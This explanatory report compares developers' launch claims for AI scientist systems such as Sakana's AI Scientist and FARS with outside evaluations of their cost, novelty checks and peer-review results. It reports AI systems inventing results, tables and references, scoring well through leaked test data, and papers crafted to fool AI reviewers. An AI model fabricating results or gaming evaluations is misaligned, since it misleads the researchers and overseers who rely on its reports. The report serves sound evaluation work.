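# AI scientists: what developers announced and what independent evaluations found

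## What do developers claim for AI scientists, and what counts as an outside check?

An AI scientist is a system built on language models (programs of the kind behind ChatGPT) that carries out several stages of research, from idea to written result, with little human help. Computers have done single steps of research for decades. Early programs worked out chemical structures or searched for proofs, and newer ones predict the shapes of proteins. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, software that starts with a topic in machine learning and produces a finished paper. Other developers followed with systems for biology and materials science.

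People sometimes use "AI scientist" for any tool that automates part of scientific work. *What is an AI Scientist?*, by FutureHouse, which builds such systems, gives a stricter definition from FutureHouse co-founder Andrew White. Under this definition, a person gives the system a general direction, and it produces experimental results, an analysis and a paper on a novel discovery that could pass peer review. FutureHouse adds that no system, including its own, has fully met this standard. Because the definition requires novelty and quality, a developer who uses the term in White's sense is making a claim that somebody needs to check.

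A launch claim is a statement a developer makes, when announcing a system, about what the system can do or has done. An independent evaluation is a check by people who choose their own method and whom the developer neither employs nor pays.

### One run, from idea to paper

The AI Scientist is a convenient example because its developers have published its procedure in detail. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in four phases.

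A person names a subfield of machine learning. The language model builds a list of possible studies, each with a title, a reason for doing it and an experiment plan. The software then searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and drops any idea that is too similar to published work.

The system then writes code and runs experiments. In one version, a person supplies a template with starting code, seed ideas and a document layout. In the other, the model writes the first script itself, and the software runs many variants of the experiment in four steps: get something working, tune the settings, carry out the planned tests, then remove parts of the method to see which of them matter. The best variant from each step becomes the starting point for the next. The model writes notes after every experiment.

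The model writes the paper from those notes and plots, filling in a blank conference template section by section. It searches Semantic Scholar in 20 rounds for works to cite. An automated reviewer, which is a language model prompted to score papers as a conference reviewer would, then grades the result. The software around the model, which gives it tools, instructions and memory for a long task, is called a scaffold.

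Machine learning came first largely because all the experiments in such a run happen on a computer. In chemistry or biology, a person or a robot still has to do the bench work.

An AI scientist can use a much thinner scaffold than Sakana's. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a scope, access to papers and tools, and a standing instruction to make useful progress and not stop. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the two researchers had more drafts and proofs than they could read, and they estimate that a full review would take them months. Outside checks of AI scientists are scarce partly because producing a result now takes less work than finding out whether it is right.

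### Peer review and its automated copy

Many launch claims rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and advise whether to publish it. In machine learning, most peer review happens through conferences. Several reviewers score each submission, usually without knowing who wrote it, and the organisers decide whether to accept it. On the scale Yamada and colleagues report, a 6 is a weak accept and a 7 is an accept.

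A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, and it accepts a larger share of papers. Yamada and colleagues report that one workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Jakob Macke, a machine-learning professor quoted by Sachs (2026) in *AI researchers are coming*, remarked that some scientists do not count workshop papers as properly peer-reviewed.

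Acceptance at a main conference is itself a noisy measure of a paper's quality. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues also describe a problem specific to machine-written papers, which cost so little that a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

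Automated reviewers could make grading papers as cheap as writing them. Sakana AI said in its 2024 launch post that its reviewer had "near-human accuracy". The technical report, *The AI Scientist* (2024), bases this claim on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022, whose real decisions were public. The 2026 version of the reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to have been in the model's training data. Human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment also scored 66%.

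That figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The human and automated reviewers have equal averages but tend to make opposite errors. The human reviewers wrongly accepted 17% of the rejected papers and wrongly rejected 52% of the accepted ones, while the automated reviewer wrongly accepted 52% and wrongly rejected 17%. About 44% of the 2025 test papers had been accepted. Among those that the automated reviewer accepted, the share works out to roughly 56%, so its approval only slightly raises the chance that a paper had been accepted.

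Such a reviewer can also be gamed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites experiments in which fabricated papers written to deceive AI reviewers reached acceptance rates of up to 82%, and others in which changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content changed its score.

### Four kinds of launch claim

Some launch claims concern cost, such as Sakana AI's estimate that developing an idea into a full paper costs about $15. Readers need to know what the developer counted to judge such a figure, because the computing bill may leave out failed runs and the time people spent preparing the template.

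Other claims are that an AI-generated paper passed peer review, as in Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*. The significance of such a claim depends on the venue, how many papers were submitted, and who picked them.

A third group of claims concerns working time saved. In *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) announced a system that its test users estimated does in one day what would take them six months. Such claims compare the system's measured time with an estimate of how long people would have needed. They can also leave out the time people spend checking the output. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

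Developers' boldest claims are about discoveries. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic wrote that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system". For this to be true, the enzyme system must be real, nobody can have reported it before, and Claude, rather than the people working with it, must have made the discovery. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

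### Kinds of check, from the least independent to the most

Developers are the first to test their own systems, and they have the best access. Only the developer sees every failed run, and there is good reason to believe it when it reports faults in its own product. Sakana AI, for example, conceded in its launch post that its system can implement ideas wrongly or compare them unfairly with older methods. Such tests can establish what a system did under the conditions the developer chose, but not whether those conditions were typical, because the same people picked the tasks, the measure of success and the results to publish.

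Outside experts invited by the developer bring knowledge it may lack, and often unpublished data to compare with the machine's answer. They can establish that a specialist finds a particular result sound, but the developer usually decides what they look at. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, find this pattern in safety testing, where evaluators come in when a company opts for testing or pays for it, and the company sets the terms either way. Developers have reportedly restricted evaluators' access and given them very little time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) names minimum conditions that also suit scientific claims: evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on the outcome.

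A rival developer's evaluation technically counts as independent, because the rival takes no money from the company it examines. The rival has a strong incentive to find faults, but it also has its own product to promote. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 15 papers from each of five systems for reproducible scores, breaches of the task's rules, invented references and agreement between the described method and the code. The developers' own system came out ahead on all four checks, though they acknowledge that a mismatch between Sakana's system and the test tasks distorts two of the comparisons. The individual faults found in such an audit are good evidence because others can verify them, for example by looking up whether a cited paper exists. The ranking is much weaker evidence because the developers of the top-ranked system also designed the audit.

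Outsiders with no product at stake can obtain the system and run it themselves. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the main professional society for computing, calls a result reproducible if an independent group gets it again with the original authors' materials, and replicable if the group gets it with materials it developed itself. A rerun can establish how often a system works when outsiders run it and how much help it needs, but it is little help in judging whether a result is new. It also covers only one model with one scaffold on one date, and a later model may succeed where the tested one failed. Outsiders can do a rerun only if the developer releases enough to run. Working files also help people who only want to audit a paper. In a study that *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports, auditors looking for hidden errors of method were right 53.7% of the time from the paper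 alone, hardly better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with the files.

Kirgis and colleagues developed a related test, the shadow evaluation. An agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. But the graders know that a machine wrote the text, and they may favour their own approach. The method is also slow; the first study covered two papers.

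Outsiders can search earlier literature to check a claim of novelty, and they need only the published claim to do it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 machine-written proposals and papers had copied something, and to look for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a one-to-one copy of an existing method), with 4 for heavy uncredited borrowing. Twelve documents (24%) received a 4 or 5 that the source papers' authors confirmed. Automated novelty checks had missed the copying. In an earlier study, human judges who were not looking for sources had rated proposals made by largely the same method as more novel than human ones. Experts told to expect copying may see too much of it, so the confirmation matters, although the source papers' authors have an interest in being credited. Gupta and Pruthi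 consider their figure a lower bound because the experts had limited time. A single earlier paper can disprove a claim of novelty, but a search that finds nothing does not prove the work is new. Nor does this kind of search test whether the result is correct.

Mathematics has a check that does not depend on anyone's good faith. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. The program cannot check whether the formal statement matches the announced result. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) leaves that comparison to people, along with the question of whether the result matters.

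Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, use a school inequality to show how a verified proof can cover less than the intended claim. The inequality √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 holds for any two numbers *a* and *b* that are zero or greater. Suppose an AI agent writes the theorem in Lean with the condition that both numbers are at least 1. Lean will accept a correct proof, and the label "verified" will be accurate, but the theorem won't cover *a* = ½. Mickus and Petkevičius found the same problem in a collaborative project on fast multiplication. Five of its ten sub-projects were marked as proved, but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants.

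### Five verdicts

A launch claim can have one of five statuses. It has *held* if outsiders confirmed it as an ordinary reader of the announcement would understand it. It has *held in a narrower form* if it is true only with a restriction that the announcement left out or played down. It has *failed* if outsiders found its central statement to be false. It is *withdrawn* if the developer took it back or corrected it; pulling a paper from a conference while standing by the result does not count. It is *untested* if no outsider has published a check, however good the developer's own evidence is.

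The narrower form is the hardest of these to recognise, because the original sentence may contain no error. For example, a company might announce, "In a single weekend, our AI scientist found a compound that kills drug-resistant bacteria." Outsiders repeat the laboratory test and confirm that the compound kills the bacteria. They also learn that the weekend run produced a list of 200 compounds, that the company's chemists chose twelve and tested them for five months, and that a 2009 paper had described the winning compound's effect on a related strain.

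The system placed a compound with a known antibacterial effect on a list of 200, and chemists later showed that the compound kills a resistant strain in a dish. Every word of the announcement is true, since the compound was on the list by Sunday night and does kill the bacteria. But most readers will have understood that the machine singled out the compound, that the whole job took a weekend and that nobody had known of the effect. A verdict that the claim has held is of little use unless it also states the narrower version that held.

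Different facts would have changed the verdict on this announcement. The claim would have held if the run had returned that one compound, the killing effect had already been predicted, and no earlier paper had described it. It would have failed if the bacteria had survived in the outsiders' dishes. It would have been withdrawn if the company had discovered a contaminated sample and retracted the announcement. It would have been untested, but not necessarily false, if the company had kept the compound's structure secret, because nobody outside could have repeated the experiment.

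## What does a machine-written paper cost, and what does the money buy?

When Sakana AI launched the first AI Scientist in August 2024, it said the software "automates the entire research lifecycle", produces papers for $15 each, and reviews papers at a near-human level. The company released the code, so outsiders could try the software themselves.

### Where the $15 comes from

The technical report, *The AI Scientist*, covers twelve runs, in which Sakana's team tried four language models on three templates. Each run began with about fifty ideas, and the cost per finished paper varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, turned 154 ideas into 83 papers for about $750, or $9 each. OpenAI's GPT-4o finished only 45 papers from 154 ideas for about $900, or $20 each, partly because the document files it wrote often failed to compile. DeepSeek Coder, a cheap model with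 downloadable weights, produced 90 papers for about $30, although many lacked sections or results. Sakana's summary figure of $10 to $15 per paper lies between the prices for the Claude and OpenAI models. It accounts for failed ideas, since the totals cover whole runs.

Sakana's listed costs appear to exclude the machines that ran the experiments. Each run took about 12 hours on eight H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips), or about 96 chip-hours. The $10 Sakana lists for a DeepSeek run would not cover renting that much computing. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips would add $192 to a run and between $5 and $10 to each Claude paper. The actual added cost may be smaller, because the experiments were tiny and, according to Sakana, would have run about as fast on cheaper chips.

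Sakana was open about much of what went wrong. In its launch post, it acknowledged that the software implements ideas wrongly, makes unfair comparisons, has trouble telling which of two numbers is larger, and cannot see its own figures. It disclosed more in its technical report. One generated paper called a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement" and misidentified the chips used. An early version of the software was told always to include a certain kind of table, and it sometimes invented the table when it had not run the tests. Some ideas for better language models scored well only because the code leaked the text that the model was supposed to predict. Sakana's team recommends treating the papers as hints of ideas to follow up and not taking their scientific content at face value.

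The launch post also said the system can produce papers its own reviewer rates as a "Weak Accept" (a 6) at a top conference. The twelve runs produced 290 papers, and only one run included a paper that reached that score.

### What happened when outsiders ran it

In February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, which they believed was the first thorough outside assessment based on using the software. They declared in the paper's first version that they had no affiliation with Sakana. Baumgart, a third-year bachelor's student with strong programming skills and basic knowledge of machine learning, installed and ran the software, with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o as the language model.

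They chose a topic from their own field, recommender systems, which are programs that predict what a user will like. The task was to make a simple film recommender use less energy, with a standard dataset of 100,000 film ratings. They had expected to type in a request and wait, but they first had to prepare a template that included 255 lines of working experiment code in a special format. Sakana's launch post mentions a starting codebase, but readers can easily miss this because the post also promises a "fully AI-driven system".

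The software generated ten more ideas from two seed ideas. It then searched Semantic Scholar for each idea, reading up to ten results per query, and labelled all twelve as novel. One of them was micro-batching, a textbook technique in which a model learns from small groups of examples at a time. The people who had supplied the two seeds knew that neither was new. Semantic Scholar had papers using exactly the same name as one seed, but the finished manuscript cited none of them. In earlier trials, the software had occasionally rejected an idea as already known.

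Sakana's launch post says the search is there "to make sure its idea is novel", but the search did not ensure this. Gupta and Pruthi likewise found that automated checks missed heavy borrowing, as described above. Sakana's team has answered criticism of this kind in *Nature*. According to a post by Beel's research group, the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), the team argued that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions common among human authors. That may be a fair defence of a thin reference list, but not of a filter meant to discard known ideas before anyone spends money on them.

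Five of the twelve experiments never ran because the software could not fix its own coding errors and often cycled through the same faulty versions. Of the seven that ran, at least one was worthless. It tested a seed idea called e-fold cross-validation. Researchers commonly test a model by splitting the data into several parts and repeating the training, each time holding out a different part. The e-fold method saves energy by choosing a smaller number of repeats, *e*. The software planned to try *e* = 2, 3, 4 and 5 but kept it at 2 throughout, and it did not rerun the standard method for comparison. Its results made the new method look more accurate than the standard one, although by design it can at best match the standard result while using less energy.

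Another manuscript described its algorithm as energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had risen. It included no test of whether the one-second difference was meaningful.

All seven completed experiments produced manuscripts of six to eight pages. The manuscripts had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four manuscripts had missing figures, repeated passages or unfinished sections, one of which consisted of the words "Conclusions Here". Four contained wrong or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues thought that reputable conferences would reject all the manuscripts, but that a student might pass a course with one if the instructor did not look at the code.

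In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan, a student at the same university, later repeated the exercise for a course that Beel helps to run, using the same model version and film ratings with a ready-made template. Three of eight experiments failed. The software labelled four of its five ideas as novel, but in Papoyan's informal judgement all five were already known. The five manuscripts had a median of four references, none later than 2019, and several showed empty frames with file names where plots should have been. This is good evidence that the faults were not a fluke of one installation, but it is little evidence about other topics, since hardly anything in the set-up had changed.

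### How far the rerun can be trusted

The two Siegen exercises had 8 failures in 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere between about 19% and 64%, even if the attempts were independent. Beel and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one template and one research area. They also used a model that Sakana's team considered second best. A more experienced operator might have written a richer template, and better models have appeared since.

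Judging by Sakana's own tables, however, the student completed experiments at about the same rate as the software's makers. In Sakana's runs with GPT-4o, 69 of the 136 ideas that passed the novelty check (51%) led to a completed experiment, and with Claude 57% did. Baumgart's figure was 58%. A better model would probably have done more to improve the manuscripts than to prevent crashes.

The evaluators compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they were impressed that a machine could do even that with so little help. They expected better technology to solve the remaining problems. Beel and colleagues published the final version of the evaluation in the journal *SIGIR Forum* in June 2025 with a new subtitle, "Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?"

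Sakana's claim to have automated the whole research cycle therefore held only in a narrower form. Once a person has written a working experiment, the software can go from idea to manuscript unattended, and it does so for roughly half of its ideas. It makes small changes to the experiment. In the Siegen run, its first round of edits added 8% to the code on average, and each later round added less than 2%. Beel and colleagues quote one statement in which Sakana did qualify its claim, saying the system needs no human intervention "except for initial preparation". In the rerun, that preparation was the largest piece of human work.

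### Pricing the human hours

Beel and colleagues report a cost of $6 to $15 per paper and 3.5 hours of human involvement. The $6 comes from their own spending, since they paid OpenAI $42 in total and got seven manuscripts. The $15 is Sakana's figure, which they considered realistic for more demanding experiments. Another user, Papoyan, spent about €9 per paper, and *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) reports a cost of $16 for running the same software with GPT-4o.

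The 3.5 hours per manuscript are human working time, mainly the student's, though Papoyan mistakenly cites them as computer time. Building the template took 15 hours, and thinking up seed ideas, reading the output and refining the results took another 10. Divided among seven manuscripts, those 25 hours come to slightly more than 3.5 hours each. The figure excludes the 5 hours spent installing the software.

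Beel and colleagues did not put a dollar value on these hours of work. The table below shows the cost per manuscript at two assumed wages, $20 an hour for a student assistant and $50 an hour for a researcher. To get each figure, we added the $42 in model fees to the hours times the wage and divided the total by the seven manuscripts.

| What the price includes | At $20 an hour | At $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
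| Model fees only | $6 | $6 |
| Fees and the 25 hours | $77 | $185 |
| Fees, the 25 hours and installation | $92 | $220 |

Even at the student's wage, model fees make up only 8% of the cost when the 25 hours of work are included. The labor cost per paper would fall with practice and scale, because one template can serve many papers. If the same template had produced seventy manuscripts and the 10 hours of other work had grown in proportion, each manuscript would have cost about $39 at $20 an hour: $6 in fees, $4 for a share of the template and $29 for the other work. That last item is the hardest to reduce, because someone has to read the manuscripts to find out which ones contain invented numbers.

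Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. If only the other three count, the $542 spent on fees and student labour comes to $181 per manuscript, and the evaluators still did not consider those three publishable.

Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a comparable paper, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, which makes the software 3 to 11 times faster. The hours for humans are a guess, and they assume that the person is deliberately writing a bad paper, which Beel and colleagues note experienced researchers seldom do.

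The claimed cost of $15 per paper is about right if it covers only the language-model fees. It leaves out the cost of having a person build the experiment and check the result, and the resulting paper is not one that anyone can rely on.

### The reviewer that rejected almost everything

Sakana's launch claim of near-human reviewing relies on replacing the language model's accept-or-reject decisions with a score cutoff. The model gives each paper both a score and a decision. On the 500 conference papers that Sakana used as a test, GPT-4o's decisions rejected 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for human reviewers, and had a balanced accuracy of 60%. When Sakana's team instead accepted every paper with a score of at least 6, balanced accuracy rose to 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. For Claude, the team had to set the cutoff at 8 because its scores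 were consistently too high.

Sakana's team also reports that the machine's scores agreed better with the average human score (a correlation of 0.18) than individual human reviewers agreed with one another (0.14). Both correlations are very weak, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Beel and colleagues first gave the reviewer the seven manuscripts from their own run, and it rejected them all. The decision was right, but the reasons were poor. The reviewer often criticized the research for using a single small dataset, a limitation that came from the template. It overlooked the repeated text, the missing sections and the faulty results.

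Beel and colleagues then tested the reviewer on ten human-written papers from a public reviewing site, five accepted and five rejected. It rejected nine. Their published breakdown contradicts itself. They write that the nine included four accepted papers, but also that the one paper the reviewer accepted was one that people had rejected, which would mean it rejected all five accepted papers. Balanced accuracy was 60% if the first statement is correct and 40% if the second is, compared with 50% for random guessing.

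Ten papers are too few to overturn a result from 500, and the outcome is close to what Sakana's table shows for the reviewer's unadjusted decisions. Outsiders have not tested the accuracy figure for the adjusted version. But most people who read that a machine reviews papers with near-human accuracy will assume that it notices what a competent human would, and on the seven manuscripts it did not.

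### FARS: 166 papers for $186,000

A 2024 system running on GPT-4o is a poor guide to what newer systems can do. Analemma, an AI company, built FARS (Fully Automated Research System) to write papers about AI in bulk. Its public run began on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, reports that the system produced 166 papers in 417 hours for about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. That averages one paper every two and a half hours, but many projects ran at the same time, and a single study could take days.

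People gave FARS nine broad topics, such as memory in AI agents, and let it explore others. For each project, one group of agents searches the literature, drafts a proposal and revises it until an automated check approves it. If drafts keep failing, the software uses the best one. A second stage breaks the proposal into ordered steps, because agents tend to rush a long task and declare it finished too early. One agent then carries out the steps in order while another compares the first agent's plans with the proposal. The writing stage lists which results support each claim before it drafts any text. If an experiment shows that the idea does not work, FARS can write that up as a negative result.

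A FARS paper costs about 75 times Sakana's $15, but its figure includes the computing cluster as well as the model fees. FARS had access to 160 Nvidia chips. If Analemma paid for all of them throughout, each paper took about 400 chip-hours, compared with roughly two per idea in Sakana's runs. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster would account for about $133,000 of the total bill. That total excludes the cost of the engineers who built FARS and gave it a library of worked examples and troubleshooting guides.

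The claim about FARS's output held up. Analemma published the papers with their code and logs, and *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, which analysed the first 103 papers while FARS was still producing more, reports matching totals. No outsider has audited the cost.

### What reviewers thought of the FARS papers

Unlike most developers, Analemma released weak papers along with good ones and asked people to judge them. It chose 88 reviewers from 583 applicants, and 55 of them delivered 282 reviews covering 140 papers. The reviewers could inspect the code and raw results, and they scored each paper from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance.

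The papers received an average score of 3.23. No reviewer gave any paper an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but fourteen of those had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviewers.

The cost per acceptable paper is a rougher but more useful figure than $1,120. Counting only the 140 reviewed papers, Analemma spent about $9,800 per acceptable paper if all sixteen qualify. If the stricter group, where two of 95 papers succeeded, is the better guide, the cost rises to about $53,000. That figure could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because it depends on just two papers.

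Reviewers recorded integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers. Twenty-one reviews described fabricated results and sixteen described invented references. Reviewers complained most often about the experiments, which 93% of reviews criticized, often because they covered too few datasets to support the paper's main claim. Reviewers thought better of the papers' presentation than of their soundness or contribution.

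The evaluation was not independent, because Analemma selected the reviewers and wrote the scoring guide, in which it told them not to mark papers down for being short and to value a well-tested negative result. Two of the named reviewers are also among the company's authors. Reviewers used a language model in three quarters of the reviews, mostly for polishing and summarising. But a developer's influence would normally push scores up, so the average of 3.23 is easier to believe.

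Lei Mao (2026), an outside reader, examined one FARS paper in detail in *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*. He chose "Cap-and-Spill", which online commentators had promoted as a breakthrough. "Cap-and-Spill" is about models made up of many specialised parts, called experts, and how to send each expert its share of the text in small pieces called tokens. The standard method reserves space for the worst case, 43 tokens per expert, and most of that space stays empty. "Cap-and-Spill" proposes sending each expert up to 16 tokens first and any overflow in a second pass, and it reports a large gain in speed.

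Mao could not see where the gain came from. The second pass needs room for the other 27 tokens, so the two passes together reserve as much space as before. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the published code and his objections. The model traced the whole gain to three defects in the code for the standard method, which made the comparison unfair. It also found that the second pass had room for only 16 tokens, so the program would drop some of the data without warning. A language model prompted with a critic's suspicions may be more likely to confirm them, but Mao's arithmetic doesn't depend on the model's analysis, and anyone can check the code.

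Mao recalls that FARS was advertised as producing papers as good as the average submission to a top conference. No conference committee has judged the papers, so the claim is untested, but Analemma's own data are evidence against it. Only two papers in 95 reached the acceptance threshold, while ICLR's main conference accepted about a third of its submissions in 2025. Even though committees do not decide by average score alone, a set of average submissions should contain far more papers that reach the threshold.

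### When language models do the grading

Analemma also claims that FARS writes better papers than earlier systems. Tang and colleagues used a single automated reviewer, developed at Stanford, to score the published papers of seven systems. FARS averaged 5.00 out of 10 and the first AI Scientist 2.29, with the other five in between. Some of those averages are based on only three papers.

The same test shows that the automated scores mean little in absolute terms. Human reviewers gave the FARS papers 3.23, almost two points less than the automated reviewer did. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the automated scores only as a ranking. But they also count it in FARS's favor that its human scores exceed the automated scores of most rival systems. That comparison has no clear meaning, because nobody knows what the human panel would have given the rivals.

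Ravideshik and Kejriwal, who work outside Analemma, also found that FARS came first, using a different method. They gave 15 research proposals that FARS had written to four other systems: both versions of Sakana's AI Scientist, CycleResearcher, which was trained on peer reviews, and Data-to-Paper, which starts from a dataset. Three language models then graded the resulting 60 papers and FARS's own 15 on a scale from 1 to 5. FARS averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, depending on the grader. According to the paper's summary, the other systems scored between 1.00 and 1.87.

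The design favours FARS in several ways. FARS chose the questions and wrote its papers using its own computing cluster, while its rivals used GPT-4o to work on ideas that weren't their own. Data-to-Paper received only the data, not the proposals. Sakana's systems produced three papers per proposal, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal had a language model merge into one, so the graders never saw either system's original papers.

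Two of the graders, Gemini and Claude, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.907. Claude gave all 60 rival papers the lowest possible score, and Gemini gave it to all but one, so the correlation mostly reflects that both models rated FARS highest. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the agreement as a sign that the grading is reliable, but it does not show that the models can tell a sound paper from an unsound one, and no human graded the papers to check. The third grader, GPT-5.4, agreed only weakly with the other two (a correlation of about 0.32). It appears to have given CycleResearcher an average of 2.0, a little above the range in the summary and almost level with FARS's 2.14.

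The evidence supports only a narrower version of Analemma's claim to lead the field. Language models rate FARS's papers above those of several older systems, most clearly when FARS set the questions. Even on those questions, all three graders gave FARS's papers an average score below 3, the middle of the scale.

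## What did the acceptance of a Sakana paper at a conference workshop show?

In March 2025 Sakana AI announced that a paper by The AI Scientist-v2, the version of its software that needs no template, had passed human peer review for a workshop at that year's ICLR. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", encourages papers on negative results and the practical limits of deep learning. Sakana had permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the study.

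### How people chose the three submissions

Sakana and the organisers agreed on three submissions to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The software produced far more, and people chose among its output at every stage. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in their technical report, and the supplement to the 2026 paper by Yamada and colleagues gives the counts.

The team first prompted the software with the workshop's theme and picked two of the 25 ideas it proposed on general machine-learning topics. The team then rewrote the prompt to steer the software towards practical fields such as finance and agriculture, and picked one of the 136 resulting ideas (the 2025 report gives the number as only about twenty). Because the software's usual source of data rarely covers such fields, people also found several datasets for it, including one for detecting crop pests.

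The software then ran the full process several times for each chosen idea. People discarded attempts whose code failed or did not test the stated idea, and manuscripts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length.

| Submission | Ideas to choose from | Experimental attempts | Manuscripts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | Scores of 6, 7 and 6 |
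| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

According to Sakana, nobody edited the code, results or text of the chosen manuscripts. But machine-learning researchers had to read the drafts and check the code to find the good manuscript among 24. The team argues, correctly, that this selection only saved money, since the same three papers would have existed without it, alongside many worse ones. If Sakana had submitted all 37 manuscripts, however, the reviewers might well have accepted a much smaller share than one in three. The team acknowledges in its 2025 report that it wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, and that it left the success rate for later work.

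The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including Sakana's three. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. The successful paper's average score of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, well within the 70% that the workshop accepts. Sakana then withdrew the paper, as agreed in advance, because researchers had not yet decided whether machine-written papers belong in the same venues as human ones. The organisers therefore never made a final decision after the reviews, but they told Sakana that they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper.

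### What the paper reported, and what was wrong with it

The paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to work out 3 + 4 and 5 × 2 should also be able to work out 3 + 5 × 2. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its prediction error. The software added to this error a penalty that is larger when the network's internal representation changes sharply from one symbol of an expression to the next. The hypothesis was that smoother representations would help the network recombine what it had learned.

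On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty made no significant difference and sometimes hindered learning. Expressions with more operators were harder with or without the penalty. The software's original plan also included established language tests and machine translation, but the paper covers only the arithmetic. The workshop's reviewers asked for broader experiments, apparently unaware that the original plan had included some.

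Sakana's researchers then reviewed the paper and its code, and found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data. This is a serious fault in a study of generalisation, because a network can memorise the answers to questions in its training data. It also weakens the negative result, because a method that does help with new combinations may look useless if memorisation alone produces many of the right answers.

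Other faults were visible in the paper itself. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and one figure contradicted the text by showing that a variant of the network clearly did better than the basic version, called an LSTM. The software credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997.

Sakana's team also warned that the description of the penalty could mislead readers into thinking it applied to the hidden states, which are the network's running memory of the expression so far. The code actually applied it to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each symbol. One reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, its highest score, made this mistake and praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state. A second reviewer, who gave it a 6, reported a confidence level that means the reviewer quite likely missed central parts of the paper. The third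 did not answer Sakana's request to publish the review.

Sakana's researchers nevertheless considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for a workshop. They thought none of the three submissions was good enough for ICLR's main conference.

### The announcement's wording

In a post, Sakana called the result The AI Scientist's "First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication", although the paper was withdrawn and the workshop never published it. Sakana explained the withdrawal in the same post and, in a footnote, defined passing peer review as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. A year later in *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues wrote more carefully that the manuscript had "passed the first round of peer review".

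In the announcement, Sakana also wrote that its researchers "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers to submit. It did not mention that they had chosen the ideas or rewritten the prompt, or how many manuscripts they had picked from. The technical report, published the following month, disclosed the choice of ideas and the multiple runs.

Sakana's claim to be first was disputed within days. R&D World (2025) added an editor's note to its coverage saying that another company, Autoscience, had announced on 3 March that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its agent Carl. Sakana had said in a footnote that people wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and polished the language, and that the papers went to a track with lower requirements, where reviewers on average recommended rejection. If those details are right, Sakana was first only with a paper that no human had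 edited. The evidence that nobody edited it is Sakana's own account, although the company has released the code and all three papers.

The acceptance supported a narrower version of the main claim that a fully AI-generated paper had passed the same peer review as human work. People chose an idea, an experimental attempt and a manuscript, and three reviewers then rated the four-page result good enough for a workshop that accepts most submissions.

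### How much one acceptance can show

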